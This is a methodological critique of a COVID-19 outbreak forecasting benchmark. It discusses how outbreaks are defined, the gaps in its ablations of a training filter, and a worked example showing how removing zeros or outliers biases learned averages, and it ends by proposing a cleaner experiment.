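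Marking outbreaks with the information available at the time would give a fairer test. Lyu and colleagues did this in the LRTrend study for COVID-19 in US hospital referral regions. With a three-week window and a 5% false-positive rate, the three best data sources each detected 80–95% of outbreaks, with an average delay of less than two weeks. The outbreaks lasted 51 days on average, which would leave about five weeks to score after a typical alarm. The evaluation would also include false alarms.

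This would work less well for some of the benchmark's data. In the same study, doctor-visit data detected only 30–50% of outbreaks with the same window. The results for the three best sources are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used those sources to define the outbreaks.

### The missing comparisons

Lyu and colleagues report how the training filter changes the error over all periods and how the best combinations of changes perform in outbreaks, but not how the training filter alone affects performance in outbreaks. That comparison matters most, because a model trained without high counts should predict lower counts.

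Lyu and colleagues found that all models underpredict outbreaks, but this does not fill the gap. They measured it on the best version of each model, and some of those versions may have used the filter. If so, the underprediction could come partly from the filter removing training targets. The filter is unlikely to be the only cause, though, because the models still did worse than persistence when Lyu and colleagues chose the combination that worked best in outbreaks, which leaves the filter out wherever it does harm.

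The benchmark also removes zeros and outliers with a single filter, although removing zeros raises forecasts and removing outliers lowers them. Suppose a region has no cases on half of all days, 20 cases on 40% of days, and 400 on the 10% that fall during an outbreak. A model trained on squared error, with no inputs that distinguish these days, learns the following averages.

| Training targets left out | Learned average |
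|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Zeros | 96 |
| Outliers | 8.9 |
| Both | 20 |

Leaving out both the zeros and the outliers gives a forecast less than half the true average. Leaving out only the zeros gives one twice as high. In a region with other numbers, the two errors could nearly cancel, and the filter would appear harmless even though each exclusion distorts the forecasts.

A clearer experiment would train each model four times, as in the table, changing nothing else. It would then compare the ordinary RMSE and the average signed error in outbreak periods, in other periods and overall. For the US case data, a fifth version could exclude only values with a known reporting fault, using Johns Hopkins's published log of corrections. If this version kept most of the 20% gains without lowering the forecasts in outbreaks, the benefit of filtering would have come from removing artefacts. If the gains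 disappeared, they probably came from reducing the influence of real extremes on a model with little training data. A Huber loss or a longer history might achieve that without removing any outbreaks.
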